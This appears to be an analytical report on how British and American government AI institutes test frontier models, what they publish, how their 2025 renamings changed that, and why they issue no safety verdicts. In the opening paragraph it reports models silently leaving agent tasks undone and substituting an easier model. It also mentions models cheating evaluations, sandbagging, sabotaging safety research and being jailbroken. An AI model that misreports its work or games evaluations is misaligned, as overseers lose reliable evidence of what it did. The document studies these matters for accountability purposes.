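OpenAI also had people review the runs in which models seemed to complete its hardest agent tasks. The reviewers found that the models had left major parts undone without saying so, for example by substituting an easier AI model for the one the task required. OpenAI did not count these runs as successes. Automatic scoring alone would have overstated the models' capabilities.

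OpenAI's system card also has errors. OpenAI reported that a monitor flagged 0.17% of o1's responses as deceptive, but those responses came from o1-preview. The institutes did not test for deception that December, so their report has no figure to compare with OpenAI's.

The institutes are clearer than developers about what they withheld. US AISI and UK AISI state that UK AISI is not publishing its biology findings, and both institutes kept the details of their jailbreaks secret. Anthropic did not indicate that it had unpublished scores, although it reported that performance had improved in every risk domain. In biology, though, UK AISI omitted more than Anthropic did. OpenAI published scores on weapons-related questions without printing the questions or answers, so UK AISI could probably have published similar scores for the same models.

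## How the 2025 change of mission affected what was published

After the o1 report of December 2024, neither institute appears to have published its own report on a named American model for eleven months. During that gap, both governments renamed their institutes and described their missions in new terms. The gap began before either renaming, and the two institutes came out of it very differently, so the renamings, though an obvious possible cause, may not fully explain it.

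### The British change, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the word "security" in the name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. UK AISI would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

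Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He had told UK AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

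Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Its earlier publications mostly support both claims. UK AISI consulted the Home Office when writing requests about crime and fraud for the 2024 Claude test. It had published little on bias beyond a demonstration in February 2024, so the new limit mostly removed planned work rather than regular publications.

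### The American change, June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned US AISI into CAISI on 3 June 2025, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). His reasons were more political than Kyle's. He complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security" and said these standards would no longer limit innovators.

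The US Department of Commerce made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government. CAISI would help companies write voluntary standards, sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess both American and "adversary" systems and represent American interests against what the department called burdensome foreign regulation.

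CAISI's mission explicitly includes American models, so the new mission alone cannot explain why its reports are about Chinese ones. But in its list, the department mentioned covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems, whereas Kyle's letter had raised the possibility that any advanced model might misbehave.

Other bodies also dropped "safety" from their names. The international network that ran the Llama 3.1 pilot now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In May 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that one of the consortium's six new task groups will work on bias and the limitations of generative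 tools, so the American change did not remove bias from NIST's work altogether.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* that NASA was rushing to carry out the order in October. The renaming seems to have changed almost nothing else. The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

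### Before and after

| | UK AISI, before renaming | UK AISI, since | US AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models named | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Llama 3.1; five unnamed models in May 2024 | Claude and GPT models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro; none in the trend report | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models; American models only as comparisons |
| Tested before release | Claude and o1 | Some, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Claude and o1 | None of the models it reported on |
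| Domains | Cyber, software, safeguards, chemistry and biology (biology withheld for named models) | Named models: mainly cyber and conduct. Unnamed models: also biology, chemistry, safeguards and self-replication | Biology, cyber, software, safeguards | Cyber, software, science and mathematics; in some reports cost, hijacking, safeguards or censorship |
| Joint or separate | Joint for named models | Mostly separate; Kimi K3 joint | Joint | Separate, except Kimi K3 |
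| Numbers | Detailed in the joint reports, partial in the snapshot | Detailed for cyber and conduct, with some results only in charts | Detailed | Detailed |

The clearest loss is joint testing of unreleased American models. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they planned to expand their tests in further exercises. They published the o1 report a month later, but apparently published nothing more together on a single named model until July 2026, when they reported on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already on the market.

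UK AISI has published more since the renaming. It lists about 25 posts from the year before and about 70 from the 20 months after, a rise from roughly two a month to more than three. Many of these posts are about partnerships or software tools, so the count is a poor measure of how much readers learn about any one model. UK AISI has named more models than before, but its reports on them mostly cover cyber capability and conduct. It has not published anything on a single model as broad as the November 2024 report.

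Some of the new output follows directly from the announcement. UK AISI has written about AI-enabled crime, set out its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and published a framework for measuring how models help with fraud. Its 2026 comparison of open and closed models also fits Kyle's instruction to test both kinds.

Other posts fit the scope announced in February 2025 less well. UK AISI has studied whether chatbots mislead voters, flatter users, or admit to being AI, and how much they speed up office work. The narrower scope seems to have affected what ministers said about the institute more than what its researchers studied, with bias as the main exception.

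### American models after o1

CAISI appears to have published no full pre-deployment report on an American model since the o1 report of 18 December 2024. The reports it has published on named models are about Chinese ones. It has kept testing American models, though. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, by 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. If that total goes back to 2024, the two joint reports make up at most a twentieth of it:

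2 / 40 = 0.05

Developers have disclosed some of the unpublished work, as Anthropic did in a 2025 post about its safeguards. More recent developer documents give CAISI less credit. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since developers choose what goes into their cards.

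CAISI does publish scores for American models when it compares other models with them. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, it reported such scores to support its conclusion that the model was level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, in overall capabilities. These scores come out after the American models are released and cover only the subjects that suit the comparison, so nobody can use them to judge whether a new American model was ready for release.

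Much of CAISI's other public output is about how to measure AI. It has written about agents that cheat in evaluations and announced agreements with OpenMined, a non-profit, and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. NIST reports that under the second agreement, CAISI will support evaluation when the government buys AI systems. This may influence what agencies buy, but it does not show the public how a model performed.

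### CAISI's standing in 2026

In April the White House forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Chris Fall replaced him and left within months. The head of NIST is now acting director.

Fall was still in charge on 5 May, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. NIST wrote that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings. In principle, CAISI could see more unreleased models than before. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, called this a "striking turn" for a government that had promised light-touch regulation.

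The announcement was up only briefly. White House officials told CAISI to remove it, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The executive order of 2 June, which set up the voluntary framework for early access, assigns the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified test for advanced cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objected that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

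About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times. The newspaper also reported that CAISI was still testing models internally. CAISI nevertheless published on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and NIST has since listed an item on GLM-5.3. Officials may have made exceptions for Chinese models, or the instruction may never have covered them. Either way, CAISI had already been publishing on Chinese models before the order.

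Transformer reported that CAISI's test results seem to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision over the summer to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before that model went offline. The department has not published the test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether they supported the decision.

In September leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An audit could produce useful evidence about a company, but it is not a government test, and its findings may never be published. By November the administration had not said how it would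 monitor the companies, according to HeadTopics' *CAISSI Stops Publishing Research Amid Leadership Vacuum and White House Oversight Shift*, a summary of a later Associated Press story. The accord had no visible effect on CAISI's publications.

In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his AI czar to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in the technology. The White House later said that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force". The administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move would put the three under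 one of the officials who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office and that the center had stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress had started asking about the missing reports.

### Other explanations

Faster progress in cyber capabilities probably shaped UK AISI's output more than its new name did. It published many more reports on named models in April and May 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed sudden gains. If the change of mission had driven the choice of subject, UK AISI should have published comparable reports on fraud and child abuse material, which Kyle named alongside cyber-attacks. No title or summary on UK AISI's list names a model tested for either. The two causes are partly linked, because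 Kyle gave rising capabilities as a reason for the change of focus.

CAISI's reports are about Chinese models partly because it can test open-weight ones without the developer's permission. But UK AISI, like CAISI, relies on voluntary access from the same American companies, and it has still published unflattering findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. CAISI could also have reported on American models after their release, as it did on Chinese ones.

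CAISI is constrained by money and staff. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget by the Associated Press' estimate. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. These limits may explain why CAISI writes fewer reports and covers fewer subjects, but they cannot explain why almost all its reports are about foreign models. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 runs to 21 pages, so it has the capacity for a detailed report.

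Classified work better explains the lack of such results since June 2026. A civilian agency can usually share its results, but the NSA normally does not, and publishing a test of attack skills could help attackers. Classified work does not explain why CAISI published nothing of the kind on American models for well over a year before the order, since its stated job was to lead unclassified evaluations.

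The remaining explanation is political choice. The last joint report on an American model came out a month before President Trump took office and more than five months before Lutnick renamed the institute, so the change of government fits the timing better than the change of name. In July 2025 the AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish its evaluations of Chinese models. There seems to have been no matching instruction for American ones, and an agency that is the industry's point of contact has little reason to publish unfavorable findings about it unprompted. This explanation is an inference from the pattern, since no official has given a reason for the silence before June 2026.

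The British case is also evidence against blaming the word "security". UK AISI adopted a security mission and works with defence and intelligence bodies, yet still publishes on American models. The comparison is imperfect because the companies the institute criticises are mostly not British.

### Retreat, continuity or gain

Critics of the British change objected mainly to its scope. One told UKAuthority he was deeply concerned that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias and might not address a range of harms it had promised to tackle. He also mentioned jobs, inequality and the environment. The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected to the defence partnership and argued that frontier models' cyber vulnerabilities made them a risk in national security work.

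The objection about bias is sound. No title or summary since the renaming suggests a test for bias, and the department's other programmes that Kyle pointed to support solutions to bias and the responsible use of AI rather than tests of frontier models. Some of the wider concern has not come true, since UK AISI did go on to study AI at work. The loss of UK AISI's series of posts on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, has attracted less attention. The series ended four days before the renaming, although an example about safeguards followed in May 2025.

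There is much weaker evidence of a retreat from work on the risk that AI systems might escape human control. UK AISI has published far more on this subject under its new name than under its old one. Within a month of the renaming, it set out how it would work on both misuse and loss of control. It then published RepliBench, its test of self-replication skills, and several studies of "AI control", which means limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced its first 60 research grants, with total funding of £27 million. UK AISI also tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and investigated its own incident at length.

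Commentators disagree more sharply about the American change. Carvao (2025) argued that it shifted the focus from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. Chris MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he saw it as a sign of bipartisan support for monitoring AI.

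MacKenzie is right about the testing, which has continued and expanded to more companies. Two sources told Transformer that CAISI was doing the same testing and research as it had under President Biden. Carvao is right about what the public sees, particularly accountability. His later description of the 2026 agreements as a turn towards early review is consistent with that view, because testing has increased while disclosure has decreased.

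Some people think the White House's closer involvement might bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics of that involvement told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. So far there is no public evidence of altered findings, but outsiders could not detect any while CAISI's results on American models stay unpublished.

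## Why the reports give no pass, fail or risk rating

Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart has publicly declared a frontier model safe or unsafe to release. Both institutes ruled out such verdicts from the start, though they have changed how they do so since 2024.

### How the disclaimers changed

The early disclaimers were broad. In February 2024 UK AISI wrote that its tests were not comprehensive assessments of safety, and that it gave developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". The trade association techUK (2024) told its members that the tests would give early warnings but would not label systems safe or unsafe. In its first-year review that November, UK AISI said its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed the safety of a particular model.

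Six days later, US AISI and UK AISI published their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote that the results did not indicate whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release", because the tests covered few domains and left out other factors that affect how likely and severe a harm would be. They also wrote that their figures "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" between models. The o1 report repeats both statements.

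| Date | Publication | Limits the institutes stated |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | UK AISI on its approach | Does not designate systems as safe; not responsible for release decisions |
| November and December 2024 | Joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Results do not indicate fitness for release; comparisons are unreliable |
| September 2025 | CAISI on DeepSeek | Results are preliminary; no endorsement of any model |
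| December 2025 to July 2026 | CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Notes on method, but no general disclaimer about safety or release |
| April 2026 | UK AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | Cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended systems |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Results are preliminary; the simulated network lacks real defences |

CAISI may have dropped the release disclaimer because the Chinese models were already public and nobody was waiting for a release decision. Kimi K3 was a partial exception because UK AISI and CAISI published their findings four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights, when the company could still have held them back. They reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, but gave no opinion on whether Moonshot AI should release the weights.

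UK AISI moved from general disclaimers to specific ones. In its post on Mythos Preview, it said the model could attack small, weakly defended networks and specified where it "cannot say for sure". This is more useful than the 2024 wording because a company can work out which case applies to its own network.

### Wording that comes close to a verdict

In their public summary of the o1 tests, the institutes said that the model performed largely on par with the reference models. They had called this kind of comparison unreliable in the technical report. Being on par also doesn't show that o1 is hard to misuse, because one of the reference models, the upgraded Claude, had complied with almost every harmful request under a jailbreak the month before.

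The headline claims differed more from the disclaimers in DeepSeek's case. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*, CAISI wrote in the full report that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known limitations. NIST nevertheless announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones and that their shortcomings "may pose a risk" to national security. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

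Readers remembered the stronger versions. The South China Morning Post wrote in its headline that the report "deemed" Chinese models a security risk. Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Readers in effect treated the report as a fail for DeepSeek, although nobody had said what a model had to do to pass.

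CAISI has since made its judgements more explicit. In its report on GLM-5.2, it opened each topic with a box labelled "CAISI Overall Assessment" beside the developer's own claims, and in one case added a comment disputing part of those claims. CAISI called the model's record on safeguards and security "mixed". It had earlier called Kimi K2 Thinking "highly censored in Chinese" (CAISI, December 2025). These are ratings in the everyday sense, but most of them compare a model with others. A reader can't tell whether a model is dangerous from knowing that it is the best of its kind or eight months behind the frontier.

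One sentence in the UK government's press release for UK AISI's trend report reads like a verdict. It said that no models in the tests "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour", a claim Computer Weekly repeated. The underlying findings covered only spontaneous self-copying and open reasoning about underperforming. Experts had also jailbroken every system they tried, so "harmful" must have meant harmful without prompting. Seven months later, Mythos 5 targeted real people in a UK test. This did not make the sentence false, since it described earlier tests, but it would have surprised anyone who had taken the sentence as a general assurance of safety.

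### What a verdict would need

A pass or fail needs a threshold, and the institutes have never published one. If models failed for completing The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, five would have failed after the public already had access to them. By July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed it, and Kimi K3 was the fifth model to do so.

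A rule based on the success rate would be sensitive to luck. Suppose a model failed if it completed at least three of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail about a third of the time:

1 − (0.8^10 + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 + 45 × 0.2^2 × 0.8^8) ≈ 0.32

A more dangerous model, with a true rate of 40%, would pass about 17% of the time. GPT-5.5 would have passed based on the figure in OpenAI's system card and failed based on the one UK AISI published in May. If testers ran 100 attempts and set the limit at 30, the model with a true rate of 20% would fail only about 1% of the time, but the test could use 10 billion tokens. More money could solve this part of the problem, but it's harder to decide what success rate is too high.

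That decision depends on how a capability turns into harm. A simple version is:

added harm ≈ attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

The institutes have published evidence on parts of the middle term, but little on the others. In early work with the security company Trail of Bits, UK AISI broke a cyber-attack into stages and compared a model with experts at each stage. This was a first step towards modelling harm, but it relied on experts' judgement and did not include people working without a model for comparison. UK AISI also noted that models were often wrong and might make a novice less capable, in which case the difference would be negative. Its later study of virus protocols did compare people with and without a model, but for only one step towards a weapon.

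A verdict on a product would also have to cover the product as people use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in 2024 that the institutes were testing models, not the applications built from them. Neither the o1 tests nor UK AISI's usual cyber tests covered a model with its full public protections. CAISI came closer in its GLM-5.2 report, which tested the American models' capabilities with their filters off and their safeguards with the filters on, so readers can see what a model can do and what an ordinary user would get.

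Limited elicitation makes a pass harder to justify than a fail. More skilled testers might get a model to do something dangerous that earlier testers could not, but further testing can't undo a finding that the model did it. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they could reach firmer conclusions with longer tests, more resources, more agent designs and monitoring of the model in real use. They planned more extensive tests after release, but have apparently published none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1.

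This asymmetry may explain why UK AISI in 2026 states what a model can do but does not certify that a model lacks a capability. It also means the institutes could already have failed some models. Every system in the trend report's jailbreak tests would have failed a rule requiring models to withstand an expert attacker. Such a result would show a minister that no company had solved the problem, though it would not help a customer choose between models.

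UK AISI has worked on how to argue that a model should pass. In November 2024 it published a template for the part of a safety case that shows a model has no offensive cyber capabilities. No title or summary on UK AISI's list of posts suggests that it has applied the template to a named model.

The last requirement is someone with the authority to act on the result. The closest the American institute has come to this is its agreement to support the General Services Administration's AI purchasing. According to NIST, the agreement covers USAi, the agency's AI platform. A buyer can set its own standard and reject whatever falls short, so purchasing could produce pass or fail decisions without a new law.

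### Reasons for holding back

The main reason UK AISI gives is that its methods are immature. In 2024 it said there were virtually no established standards of best practice for safety testing. That October, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out its thinking on how outside evaluators should work. In a law firm's summary, *Evaluating frontier AI systems*, Whittaker described the points in that paper as "not recommendations, but conversation starters". Some of the uncertainty has since grown, because UK AISI has found that scores depend heavily on token budgets and that models try to cheat. These are good reasons not to call a model safe, but weaker reasons not to say that a model has failed at something specific.

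UK AISI also leaves it to others to decide what to do about its results. In its first-year review, it wrote that its tests gave governments a basis "to decide if, when and how to intervene". Computer Weekly noted that the institute was careful not to label its trend report as policy recommendations. Scientific advisers often work this way, which is sensible when they have a decision-maker to advise. But Britain has no licensing system for frontier models, so it's unclear who would decide what to do about a worrying score.

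Labs give the institutes access to their models voluntarily, which is also a reason to avoid ratings, though one the institutes are less likely to mention. A public fail could damage the relationships with labs that UK AISI's chief scientist has said it wants to preserve. This danger seems real but easy to overstate, since UK AISI published damaging findings about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and still tested another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, afterwards.

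The institutes' lack of regulatory power explains less, since consumer magazines rate cars and washing machines without being able to ban them. But a government rating carries more weight, and people harmed by a model the state had called safe would reasonably blame the state. UK AISI's refusal to guarantee even the accuracy of its feedback suggests it was aware of that kind of risk.

Security justifies keeping the tests secret, but readers would then have to trust a public pass mark without being able to check the judgement behind it. Security is a weaker reason to withhold the rating, because a one-word rating of biological risk would reveal less to an attacker than a table of scores. UK AISI published neither for the two models in the joint reports.

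### The case for verdicts

The Center for AI Policy argued after the Claude report that in any other industry a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall. The group is right that the jailbreak results had no visible consequence, but a recall normally depends on a standard that the product has broken, and no such standard existed for Claude. The institutes had also noted similar weaknesses in other models, so recalling one would have moved users to another with the same problem. The group's own proposal was milder than a recall. It asked Congress to formally authorise US AISI and let it continue its research and standards work.

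Developers can also benefit from a test that has no verdict. Anthropic and OpenAI each mentioned the joint tests in a single sentence at release, so customers learned that two governments had examined the model, but not that they had declined to judge it. The institutes could reduce this problem by working only with developers that agree to print the disclaimer whenever they mention a test. They could not easily force a company to agree, but the request would be easy to meet.

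Percentages are also hard for the public to interpret. After UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented them as a warning. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, reported that it was too early to judge because UK AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Both accounts are fair, but in each a journalist supplied the verdict that the institute left out.

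A single rating would have been easier to report but less useful to the people at risk. The model could attack a company with outdated software, but nobody knew whether it could attack a well-defended bank, and one rating would not have conveyed both findings. UK AISI also directed organisations to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that certifies them. That certification works because the government has an agreed list of basic security controls that an assessor can check, and no equally settled list exists for frontier models.

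Cautious wording can also hide disagreement. US AISI never published what specialists from other agencies thought of the o1 cyber tests. If some thought the tests too easy and others thought them realistic, neither the shared disclaimer nor a one-word rating would show it. It would be better to publish the judgements with their reasons, including any dissent. CAISI's assessment boxes do part of this by putting a judgement next to the evidence and the developer's competing claim, but they give only the institute's collective view.

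### Bodies that can enforce

Unlike the institutes, the European Commission has had the authority since 2 August 2026 to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

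The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has capabilities that could pose a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. Computing power is easy to measure, so the law can apply before anybody has tested what the model can do. But the threshold is only a rough guide to danger, since a model below it can be just as good at a particular harmful task.

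Even so, the Commission does not give pass marks. Developers can release a model without its prior approval, and it mainly checks whether they have met their legal obligations. An audit required by US state law can settle a similar question, such as whether a company has followed its own safety plan, because the answer is yes or no. But a company could follow a weak plan and pass while selling a dangerous model, or neglect its procedures and fail even though its model is harmless.
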